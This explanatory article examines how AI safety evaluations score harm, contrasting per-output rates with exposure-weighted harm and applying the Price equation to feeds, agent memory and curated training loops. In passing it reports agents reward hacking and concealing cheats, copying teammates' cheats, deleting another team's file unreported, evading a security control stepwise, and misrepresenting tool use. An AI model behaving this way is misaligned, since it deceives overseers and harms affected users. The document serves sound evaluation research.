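# Measuring harm in groups of interacting AI systems: single outputs or what spreads

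## How AI outputs are scored for harm, and what happens to them afterwards

An AI safety evaluation tests how often, or how badly, an AI system behaves in ways people would not want. The system is usually a large language model or an agent. A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and code. An agent is a large language model with tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. Evaluators collect the system's outputs, rate each one for harm, and publish an average or a percentage.

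That procedure counts every item equally. Outside the test, one reply may go to a single person who ignores it, while another reaches a million readers or ends up in the working notes of a thousand other agents. Researchers disagree about how much these differences should change how they measure harm, and the question matters more now that AI agents routinely read and build on one another's work.

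### From a set of tasks to a percentage

An output is one thing an AI system produces, such as a reply, a post, a message to another agent, or the whole record of one task. A harm score rates how harmful one output is. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published with a draft guide in January 2026, divides this kind of evaluation into three stages. Evaluators first decide what they want to find out and choose a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks they can give to many models. They then run the benchmark, and finally analyse and report the results.

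To run tests, many evaluators use ready-made software such as *Inspect*, an open-source framework that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) develops with the firm Meridian Labs. A test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of prompts, each with a reference answer or grading guidance; a "solver", which gives each prompt to the model and collects the response; and a "scorer", which grades the response. The solver can be a single call to the model or an agent working in a sealed-off computer.

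A test for harm works the same way. The evaluator writes prompts or tasks that give the model an opportunity to behave badly, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon, or a coding job that an agent could fake. The model attempts each one, often several times because its responses can vary. The evaluator then needs a judge to score the sample of outputs.

The simplest scoring method is a rule that looks for a particular string of text or a particular changed file. It takes little compute but misses whatever its author did not foresee. A person with the right expertise can grade almost anything, but a report from RAND, an American research institute, describes expert grading as slow and costly. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless", is faster. For long or open-ended outputs, evaluators often use a second language model, which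 takes the output and a description of what counts as harm and returns a verdict. RAND also lists the weaknesses of these model judges: bias, low robustness, and verdicts that differ from those of experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical subjects.

How well a model judge performs depends on the case. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. They used hidden tests, model judges and a detector for edited test files to find cheating, and compared the results with human review. The model judges were highly effective where the cheating was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added very little.

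Agents take longer to judge because the output is a record of everything the agent did. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI had a language model read the full sequence of reasoning and actions from hacking exercises and mark whether the agent had broken the rules at any point. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. It probably still misses some cheating, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. Asking the tested models whether they had cheated could not replace the monitor, because they did not reliably acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

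A judge can also miss harm because it cannot see the evidence. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, give the example of an agent that emails a slide deck to a group, as instructed. The record looks routine, but the group includes an address outside the company, which can be found only by looking up the members. In two of their test environments, a judge that read only the agent's record caught 35 of 66 confirmed harms, or 53%. When they added a second judge that could inspect the files and settings the agent left behind, and counted a harm if either judge reported one, the figure rose to 94%. On a third set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%, and the inspecting judge raised 14 false alarms on 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the judge that read only the record. Two evaluators can therefore report quite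 different harm rates for the same agent actions, depending on what their judges can inspect.

The last step is arithmetic. Suppose there are *N* outputs, and the judge gives each one a harm score *h*, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The reported rate is

(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* running up to *N*.

Each output carries the same weight, 1/*N*. Judging a system by this figure, or by an average of finer-grained scores, is per-output measurement.

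A current example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public table of safety results that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, or cheating on a task to satisfy whatever checks the work. The main score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 8.0%.

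*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it can't be ranked firmly against models with similar scores, but it clearly scored lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

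### After the output leaves the model

A test run ends when the judge scores the output. In ordinary use, the output goes to a person or another program. Each time a person or agent sees it counts as one exposure, so an output can have anywhere from no exposures, if nobody opens it, to millions, if it is a popular post.

The reader of an AI output is often another AI system that will then write something itself. A population is a set of AI agents, with or without people, whose outputs become one another's inputs. A team of coding agents with a shared log is a small population, and a social network where bots post among human users is a large one.

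Nobody in a large population reads everything, so something has to determine what gets through. Selection is any process that leads people or machines to show, copy, keep or train on some outputs more than others. It happens at several points on an output's route:

- Feed ranking. A social network has ten thousand new posts for a user who will look at twenty, and a ranking program picks the twenty.
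- Search and retrieval. Someone asks an assistant about a medicine, and the assistant fetches three web pages and builds its answer from them. An AI-written page with the wrong dose can mislead this person only if it is one of the three.
- Upvotes. Early readers of a forum like a post, the forum moves it up the page, and later readers see it first. The readers can be agents, as they are on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.
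- An agent's memory files. On Monday an agent finds a shortcut that gets its work accepted and makes a note of it. On Tuesday it reads the note. It kept no notes on the slower methods it tried.
- The best of several drafts. A coding tool writes five versions of a repair, runs the project's tests and hands over the version that passes. If that version passes because it has the expected answers written into it, the user receives the cheat and never sees the four honest failures.
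- Reuse as training data. A developer gathers the replies that users marked as helpful and trains the next model on them. A flattering but mistaken reply with a thumbs-up goes into the pile.

Safety researchers have begun to test some of these routes directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for instance, includes experiments on "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they add to their own memories and tools without supervision.

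Feed ranking is the easiest of the six to isolate. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which language-model agents browsed a feed of 48 items and chose which ones to endorse. The researchers reshuffled the items at every visit and varied whether the agents could see earlier likes. They were studying herding, in which agents converge on the same choices because of what other agents chose, and they expected to learn how much of it came from likes and how much from position. Nearly all of it came from position, with agents picking almost exclusively from the first few slots. Likes made a difference only among items near the top, where having any likes raised an item's chances but having more had no systematic effect. Agents didn't pick items far down the feed even when those items had strong visible support. The simulation was deliberately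 simple, with a fixed list of items and agents that had no memory of their earlier choices, so it shows the mechanism clearly but gives little idea of how large the effect would be on a real platform.

Propagation is the passing of an output, or a changed version of it, from one agent or person to the next. Not every exposure leads to propagation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how an output can spread in changed form. Vaid gave teams of coding agents problems that included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass, and instructions that forbade writing code to get around it. The agents could open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat themselves, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.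 In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every cheating agent had written its own code, so a search for duplicate text would have found nothing. Claude Opus 5.5, in the same position, instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Amplification is the exposure an output gets beyond what it would have had under a stated baseline. It is harder to determine than exposure because it involves a comparison with something that did not happen. If a post has 5,000 exposures in a ranked feed and would have had 1,000 in a feed that showed the newest posts first, its amplification against that baseline is 4,000 exposures. Against a feed in random order, the same post might show more amplification, less, or none. A claim that a platform "amplifies" something is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

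### The question in dispute

Suppose selection acts on the outputs of a population of AI agents. What should evaluators measure to find out how much harm the population does?

One approach is to keep scoring single outputs. A model must produce harmful content before it can spread, and developers can use a per-output rate to measure, before release, how often a particular model does so. The method is also practical. NIST regards automated benchmarks as especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though it accepts that they cannot serve every evaluation purpose.

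Others would measure what spreads, so that a harmful post with a million readers weighs more than one with none. The natural measure is exposure-weighted harm, the average harm score with each output weighted by its number of exposures. Much of the motivation comes from work on groups of agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon be interacting with one another. They call for simulations of whole groups, partly to study "selection pressures", by which they mean the ways that training and people's choices of agents can favour undesirable behaviour. They do not propose exposure weighting itself, but an evaluator who scores outputs in isolation cannot detect the effects that worry them.

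Pierucci and colleagues propose a third approach, measuring the rules of interaction: who can see whose outputs, in what order agents act, what they remember, and how the feed sorts what it shows. They find the other two approaches inadequate because studying one agent leaves out the group, and tallying what happened across the group does not identify the rule that produced the result or the setting a designer could change to prevent it.

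Their 48-item feed can illustrate how the three measurements differ. If four of the items are harmful, an evaluator who scores outputs rates all 48 and reports that one in twelve is harmful. An evaluator who measures spread calculates what share of the agents' exposures went to those four. That share is also one in twelve if the harmful items get attention in proportion to their number, and higher or lower if they get more or less. An evaluator who measures the rules keeps the same items, changes how the feed orders them, and records how much the agents' choices change.

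## How selection changes harm when no output changes

The gap between a per-output harm rate and exposure-weighted harm has an exact formula.

Let *w* be the number of exposures an output gets and *h* its harm score, as before. E[ ] is the average over all outputs, each counted once, so E[*h*] is the ordinary per-output rate. The covariance of *w* and *h*, Cov(*w*, *h*), equals E[*wh*] − E[*w*]E[*h*]. It is positive if more harmful outputs tend to get more exposures, negative if they tend to get fewer, and zero if there is neither tendency.

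Exposure-weighted harm is E[*wh*] / E[*w*]. Rearranging the definition of covariance and dividing by E[*w*] gives

E[*wh*] / E[*w*] = E[*h*] + Cov(*w*, *h*) / E[*w*].

Per-output measurement reports E[*h*] and leaves out the covariance.

### A thousand posts, ten of them harmful

Suppose a model writes 1,000 posts, of which 10 are harmful, and readers see each harmless post once and each harmful post five times. That makes 990 + 50 = 1,040 exposures, of which 50, or 4.8%, are to harmful posts. In the formula, E[*h*] is 0.01, E[*w*] is 1.04 and E[*wh*] is 0.05, so the covariance is 0.05 − 0.0104 = 0.0396. Dividing by 1.04 gives 0.038. The model's own rate of harmful posts accounts for 1 percentage point of the 4.8, and selection accounts for the other 3.8.

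Now suppose the posts spread: every exposure leaves one copy behind, such as a repost or a note in an agent's memory, and readers again see each harmful copy five times as often as each harmless one. In the second round there are 250 harmful exposures and 990 harmless ones, so the harmful share is 20%. In the third round there are 1,250 and 990, so it is 56%. Nobody has written a new harmful post or edited an old one. If the evaluator draws another 1,000 outputs from the model, about 10 will be harmful, as before.

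The odds of harmful to harmless start at 1 to 99, and each round multiplies them by five: 5 to 99, 25 to 99, 125 to 99. A model with a tenth of the harm rate starts at 1 to 999 and reaches 125 to 999 after three rounds, a harmful share of 11%. Lowering the model's harm rate therefore helps a great deal, but 11% is still far above the 0.1% that would be measured in its safety test. If the model never produces anything harmful, selection can't raise the harmful share above zero.

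The example assumes that the factor of five stays constant, which is unlikely over many rounds because audiences get bored or run out. It also specifies only how well harmful posts spread compared with harmless ones. Whether either kind grows in number depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new copies made from each copy.

Selection can also reduce readers' exposure to harm. If readers see harmful posts half as often as harmless ones, the first round has 5 harmful exposures out of 995, or 0.5%. The share falls to 0.25% in the second round and 0.13% in the third. By the third round, the per-output rate of 1% overstates the harmful share of what readers see by a factor of about eight. The algebra doesn't favour either case, and only data on real audiences can determine the sign of the covariance.

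### When copies differ from the original

So far every copy has been as harmful as its original. People and agents also summarise, translate and rewrite what they pass on, and a summary of medical advice can lose the word "not". Write Δ*h* for the change in harm score between an output and its copy (or the average change, if it has several copies). The average score among the copies is then E[*w*(*h* + Δ*h*)] / E[*w*], and subtracting the original average, E[*h*], leaves

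change in average *h* = Cov(*w*, *h*) / E[*w*] + E[*w*Δ*h*] / E[*w*].

Biologists call this the Price equation, after George Price, who published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it for "parents" and "offspring", where *w* is a parent's fitness, its relative contribution to the next generation. He scales fitness to average 1, so E[*w*] drops out of his version. The covariance is the selection term, and the other is the transmission term, which covers change that comes from offspring differing from their parents. Neither term depends on genes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies the equation to language, on the grounds that it holds for any mode of transmission, including learning and culture.

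If 2% of the 990 harmless copies in the fivefold case turn harmful in copying, they add 19.8 harmful copies on average, bringing the harmful total to 69.8 out of 1,040, or 6.7%. The model's own rate contributes 1.0 percentage point, selection 3.8 and transmission 1.9. In later rounds these effects compound, because selection multiplies the copies that have just turned harmful.

| Harmful share of exposures | Harmful seen 5 times as often | Harmful seen half as often | 5 times as often, and 2% of harmless copies turn harmful |
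|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own outputs | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Round one | 4.8% | 0.50% | 6.7% |
| Round two | 20% | 0.25% | 28% |
| Round three | 56% | 0.13% | 67% |

Copying errors also mean that harm can spread even when none of the model's original outputs are harmful. Under the same two assumptions, the harmful share rises from zero to 2% after one round, 11% after two and 40% after three.

A copy can change a great deal while *h* stays the same, as the rewritten cheats in Vaid's coding teams did. Transmission can also reduce harm, for instance when people who pass on a false claim add a correction.

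Price also rewrote the selection term as a slope multiplied by a variance, which explains why the harmful share climbs slowly and then fast. With yes-or-no harm scores, the slope is the difference in average exposures between harmful and harmless outputs, here 5 − 1 = 4. The variance is the harmful share times the harmless share, here 0.01 × 0.99, and multiplying it by the slope gives the same 0.0396 as before. The variance is small when nearly all outputs are harmless and largest when half are harmful. Selection therefore adds 3.8 percentage points in the first round, 15 in the second and 36 in the third, even though readers' habits stay the same.

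The equation doesn't predict anything, because it follows from the definitions of its symbols and is true of any population. Some critics therefore call it vacuous, and compare it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this explanation is useful to a child who doesn't yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation's purpose is to define selection in general. That seems about right for measuring harm. The equation gives an evaluator two quantities to look for, how exposure varies with harm and how copying changes harm, but she has to measure both again in every round.

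### Three things a per-output score can miss

Critics of per-output measurement often say it "cannot see" the effects of selection. The phrase covers three separate problems that need different fixes.

The simplest error is using the wrong weights. An evaluator correctly scores all 1,000 posts in a platform's archive and reports that 1% are harmful, but 4.8% of what readers saw was harmful. She already has every output she needs, and can correct the figure by weighting each score by the post's view count.

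View counts don't help if she took her sample before selection began. A developer who tests a model before release has no views to count, and none of the altered copies exist yet. Even if she waited for the view counts and applied them to her original scores, she would still get 4.8% in the version with copying errors, when the true figure is 6.7%, because the missing harm comes from altered copies of outputs she had rightly scored as harmless.

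The remaining fault is that some harm isn't a sum over outputs. Suppose 100,000 people ask an AI assistant where to keep their savings, and it recommends the same sound bank to all of them. Each answer is good advice, but if most of those people follow it and later panic at the same time, the bank may fail. Every *h* is 0, so E[*wh*] and the covariance are both 0 whatever the exposures are. AI systems may give more similar answers as they learn from one another. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, found that such training can give models concepts missing from their original data, but can also make their performance on shared tasks more alike.

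An evaluator can correct both the wrong weights and the early sample by sampling exposures instead of outputs. She picks page views at random, say one in every thousand, and scores whatever was on the screen. An output's chance of selection is then its share of all exposures, so the plain average of her scores estimates E[*wh*] / E[*w*] without further weighting. Altered copies enter the sample in proportion to their readers, and her estimate becomes 6.7%. This method also fails in the bank example, because every answer scores zero. She might notice that all the answers name one bank if she compared them, but she would then be measuring a property of the whole set, which a judge who reads one answer at a time cannot measure.

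Sampling by exposure matters most when a few outputs reach far more people than the rest. Suppose 999 posts get 100 views each and one harmful post gets 100,000. The harmful post accounts for about half of all views, so the true exposure-weighted harm is about 50%. Suppose an evaluator draws 50 posts at random, with every post equally likely, and weights them by views. She has a 95% chance of missing the harmful post and reporting zero harm, and a 5% chance of including it and reporting about 95%. If she draws 50 views instead, about 25 of them will be of the harmful post, and her estimate will usually be within 15 points of the true figure.

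### When selection reaches the training data

In the examples above, selection left the model alone. It stops doing so once developers train on what selection has kept.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded answers more likely. Here, *w* is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. An answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so the transmission term is zero and any change in average flattery comes from the covariance. Training can therefore strengthen a trait that nobody rewards, if that trait tends to appear in answers that earn a reward.

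Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each problem came with a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer, and the model was rewarded only for correct answers, never for following the hint itself. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect on the model's answers by the end of training. When the hints were right 50% of the time, one run in three produced a model that followed nearly every wrong hint. At both 75% and 90%, two runs in three did. The covariances, added up over 100 training steps, matched the measured change to within 1.6 percentage points. They present this as a way of accounting for changes after they happen, since computing *w* requires the model from both before and after the step.

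Users can do the selecting as well. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, the user enlarges a favourite, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged ones for others to train on. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where a loop of this kind ends up. In their mathematical version, a model produces *K* outputs and a user picks one of them. Each output *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), which stands for how much users like it, and the chance that the user picks it is

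e^*r*(*x*) / (the sum of e^*r* over all *K* outputs).

The developer trains the next model on the picks alone, and the cycle repeats.

When *K* is large, each cycle multiplies the probability of an output by e^*r*(*x*) / E[e^*r*]. This is the earlier exposure weighting, *w* / E[*w*], with liking replacing exposure. If users' reward is 1.6 (the natural logarithm of 5) higher for harmful outputs than for others, one cycle takes a model from 1% harmful outputs to 4.8%. With four candidates to choose from, the same difference in reward takes it to about 2.5%, because no output's probability can rise more than *K*-fold in a cycle. Unlike the harm in the feed, this harm shows up in a per-output test of the new model.

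Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^*r* rises in every cycle by at least

((*K* − 1) / *K*) × Var[e^*r*] / e^*r*\*,

where Var is the variance and *r*\* is the highest reward that the first model can reach. Growth stops only when all the outputs are equally well liked. Their main theorem is that the model converges to the first model's own distribution restricted to its best-liked outputs, and everything else dies out. For harm, this means that the long-run rate is the share of harmful items among the outputs that users like best. If users like honest answers best, the loop removes the dishonest ones. If a flattering falsehood beats every honest answer, even slightly, the loop ends with nothing but flattering falsehoods, however rare they were at the start.

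The proof assumes that users' tastes are fixed and have a ceiling, that the first model already produces some top-rated outputs, that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly, and that the data contains only picks. Real training breaks all of these assumptions to some degree, and breaking the last one matters most. When the developer mixes in material from a fixed reference source, such as real photographs, average reward still rises above its starting point. But if picks make up less than one part in *K* of the mixture, the theorem gives an upper bound on how far the model can ever drift from the reference.

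Experiments with small image models are consistent with this. Ferbach and colleagues used ten classes of image and rewarded images that looked like aeroplanes. Within ten cycles, the model produced almost only aeroplanes. They then rewarded images that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label was. The mix of classes still became uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Adding real images kept the classes roughly even while the reward still increased.

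Later papers relax the assumptions one at a time:

- Some of the people choosing may be malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that adding a limited amount of real data does not defend the model against them.
- The company and its users may both select. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), perfect agreement between the two speeds up the loss of variety, and if they share a single favourite output the model ends up producing only that.
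- Several models may train on one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) covers this case, in which well-meant choices by users can make a model worse.
- Tastes may shift towards whatever the model produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove that without reference data, any output with a large enough head start takes over.

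In experiments by Wei and colleagues, a model whose users initially preferred aeroplanes went from producing about 10% aeroplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds, and one whose users initially preferred cats shifted to cats. When 90% of each training batch was real images, both models ended up with nearly the same even mix. Their theorem guarantees a single end point if users' picks make up a small enough share of the training data. Under this experiment's settings, that means less than one pick in ten billion training items, so the evidence that 10% is small enough comes from the experiment.

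All of these models take the curators' tastes as given. Moloch's Bargain examined the separate question of whether real or simulated audiences prefer harmful content, using experiments in which language models competed for customers, voters and followers.

### The "Simpson's paradox of safety"

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a June 2026 survey by Lin, Deng and colleagues, covers agents that rewrite their own memories, tools or underlying models as they work. It uses the name "Simpson's paradox of safety" for this effect, in which each agent meets its safety requirements while competition pushes the population towards unsafe behaviour. Safety checks take time and block some profitable actions, so agents that run fewer checks tend to win, and whoever runs the system keeps the winners.

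In Simpson's paradox proper, a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data because the groups' relative sizes have changed. This can happen to harm rates. Suppose agent A cuts its harm rate from 1% to 0.8% and agent B cuts its rate from 10% to 8%, while B's share of all exposures grows from 10% to 50%. Both agents have become safer, yet the population's rate has risen from 1.9% to 4.4%. When the Price equation is applied to agents instead of outputs, selection accounts for an increase of 3.6 percentage points and the agents' own improvement for a decrease of 1.1.

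Selection alone can't make a population of safe agents unsafe, which is the change the survey describes. A weighted average can't be higher than its highest member, so if every agent has a harm rate below 5%, no shift of exposure among them can push the population's rate above 5%. Either the agents themselves must get worse or the harm must belong to the group as a whole, as in the bank run. Lin and colleagues seem to have both in mind. They calculate, for example, that losing 1% of safety compliance in each generation adds up to a 40% loss after 50 generations. They also conclude that evaluators cannot detect the paradox by testing agents in isolation. That is true of harm that belongs to the group, but retesting the current agents one by one would reveal gradual erosion.

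The survey calls the phenomenon only "analogous" to Simpson's paradox, so the name is loose. It supports the claim with a single earlier paper and no measurements of its own. The experiments it reports instead test whether malicious instructions persist in two open-source agent systems.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) measures a related effect. Language models played a game in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, and everyone risks losing what they kept if the pot falls short of a target. Whoever pays least does better than the rest of their group. When the researchers chose models by how well they did relative to others in their group, selection favoured the lowest contributor, Qwen3-235B. At one high-risk setting, groups chosen this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups chosen at random. In populations of seven or eight agents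 and upwards, selection favoured a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. No model changed its behaviour, and the harm from selection appeared only in the number of groups that missed the target.

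## The case for scoring single outputs

Defenders of per-output measurement start from the fact that a model must write a post before a feed can promote it. They add that some harm needs no spread and that a developer can score outputs before release. They also argue that each output has a producer who can fix the fault, while other people mostly control how far the output spreads. These arguments vary in strength.

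### A low enough rate at the source

Let *r* be a model's rate of harmful outputs, *N* the number of outputs and *M* the largest number of exposures that any one output can get, copies included. Then

harmful exposures ≤ *r* × *N* × *M*.

A feed or a crowd can push the total towards this ceiling but never past it. If the developer halves *r*, the ceiling halves, whatever readers like.

A low rate of harmful outputs can still allow a lot of harm, because the number of outputs and the number of people each one reaches can both be very large. A rate of 0.01% would look excellent in a table of safety results, but over a billion outputs it means 100,000 harmful ones. If each is a private reply with a single reader, there can be at most 100,000 harmful exposures, but if any of them could reach a million people, the limit rises to 100 billion, which is too high to be reassuring.

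Repeated copying makes the requirement stricter. If harmful copies have a fivefold advantage, as in the earlier example, the model's own rate of harmful outputs must be below about 1 in 12,000 to keep the harmful share of exposures below 1% after three rounds, and below about 1 in 1.5 million to do so after six.

Rates that low are hard to establish. If a model gives no harmful reply to 1,000 test prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, and 0.3% of a billion is three million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a much larger test that replays real conversations, but even that cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily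 Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a behaviour that appears in 1 in 200,000 messages would occur about 12,500 times a day.

The bound is therefore useful when the evaluator has measured *r* on the kind of requests users send, something caps *M*, and copying does not turn harmless outputs into harmful ones. A chat assistant that answers people in private comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, unlike a bot that posts on an open network.

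It also fails when people or agents assemble harm from harmless parts, since every part scores zero and so does *r*. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that this can happen with two very simple agents. One only sends a code number. The other takes a dangerous action if it receives its own code number, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone on every input, but the pair is dangerous exactly when the numbers match.

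Approving agents one at a time cannot solve this. If senders A1 and A2 have numbers matching those of receivers B1 and B2 respectively, then A1 is safe with B2 and A2 is safe with B1, but A1 is dangerous with B1. A list of approved agents that allows every safe pair has to include all four, so it also allows the dangerous pair. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) similarly proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately can reach it by combining their capabilities.

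Both proofs use invented agents, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. In experiments, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that combinations of models produced several kinds of harmful content at much higher rates than either model did alone. For code with security holes, Franco and Gershenson give the rates as 43% of trials for combined models and 3% for single models.

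### One reply, one reader

If a model gives one person working instructions for a chemical weapon, the harm doesn't depend on anyone sharing them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe risks where "even a single failure can be catastrophic". Weighting harm by exposure handles such cases badly unless the harm scores reflect severity, because a reply seen by one person would count for less than a mildly insulting post with 10,000 readers.

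But an average over outputs buries the reply just as deeply, at a weight of 1/*N*. What a developer needs here is the chance of at least one failure. If the queries have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of producing the dangerous answer, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after a million queries and over 99.99% after ten million, although the average failure rate is the same in both cases. The argument therefore supports judging outputs one at a time, which is how anyone would recognise the dangerous reply, but it gives little support for then averaging the scores.

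Jones and colleagues also show how to estimate this risk from a small test. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, even if it hasn't done so, and look at the ten most dangerous queries. On a suitable scale, the danger of the worst query rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they extend the line to the size of the real deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, and it can't account for a kind of request that nobody has tried.

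### Scores before release

An evaluator can score single outputs before people see them, whereas exposure can only be counted afterward. The evaluator can also run the same test on the next model and compare the scores.

The usual objection is that test prompts are artificial, so the score is a poor guide to what users will get. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the best answer so far in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that ChatGPT users had with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. The same grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in real traffic. They used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

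When a misbehaviour's real rate changed by at least half between models, the replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's older test of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the replay was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Realistic conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Asked to pick out evaluations, GPT-5.2 flagged about 5% of real conversations, about 5% of replayed ones, and nearly all of the traditional tests.

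For GPT-5.4, the predictions by Williams and colleagues were about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many of the rates barely changed. Their worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, a 21-fold error that they attribute mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product.

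The sampling matters more to the dispute over spread than the errors do. Williams and colleagues give every user message the same chance of selection and simulate one reply to each one selected. This method estimates E[*h*] well, but it doesn't account for how far a reply later travels.

### Who can fix it, and who controls its reach

A harmful output comes from a particular model, and the company that trained the model can retrain, restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can do the same to an audience. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. Staff were using an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better, added monitoring and then restored limited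 access.

Scoring single outputs works best when one company's model did all of the harm. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that scams and propaganda campaigns seldom stay on one platform and sometimes involve several AI models at different stages. Once another company's agent has summarised or rewritten an output, two producers have contributed to the result. In the case of the matching code numbers, neither agent has a fault that its developer could find by testing it alone.

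It is even harder to hold a developer responsible for reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of AI-generated posts, some of which got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting accounts was probably a main cause. If so, a developer that scored its model by views would partly be measuring how popular the accounts were, and the score could change even if the model stayed the same.

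Developers can sometimes observe reach. OpenAI counted views for a network called "Newstop Africa", whose TikTok videos featured an AI newsreader, and the counts ranged from 87 to 63,300. It placed another operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which grades how far a campaign has spread. These measurements are patchy because they were made after the fact, from public pages, and only for operations that investigators had already found.

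The argument is weakest where the company that makes the model also selects what gets seen. Google and Meta develop models and run social platforms. A firm that puts a hundred coding agents on a project decides which of them can read the shared log and can record each time they do, so it has no reason to treat exposure as someone else's responsibility.

### Why not just score what circulates?

A defender of single-output scoring might answer that none of this requires a new kind of measurement, because evaluators could keep the same judge and sample exposures instead of outputs, as described earlier.

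Scoring a random sample of page views is a sound way to estimate exposure-weighted harm, but it measures what spreads and loses most of the advantages of scoring single outputs, even if the judge is the same. It requires viewing records, which exist only after release and which the developer often lacks. An altered copy may have several authors, so its score can't be attributed to one model. The sample will also almost never include the single private reply that matters most.

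### From replies to whole runs

Evaluators have had more success with scoring a larger unit. OpenAI found that its long-running model could get round a security control through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's new monitor reads the whole run so far and can pause it. When staff replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases.

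Williams and colleagues have also extended their replay to coding agents, using about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. A second model imitates the agent's tools, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. When the second model could draw on the original code and past tool responses, another model asked to tell the real run from the imitated one did no better than chance.

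The unit being scored can also include the agent's effects on its surroundings. Setia and colleagues compared judges that inspect the files and settings an agent leaves behind with judges that read only the agent's record. Of 127 harms across three sets of tasks, both kinds of judge caught 66, the inspecting judge alone caught 33, the record-reading judge alone caught 10, and neither caught 18. In one of the missed cases, the damage had not yet happened when the judge looked. Giving one judge both sources helped less than one might expect, because it made about half as many checks of its own when it had the agent's record.

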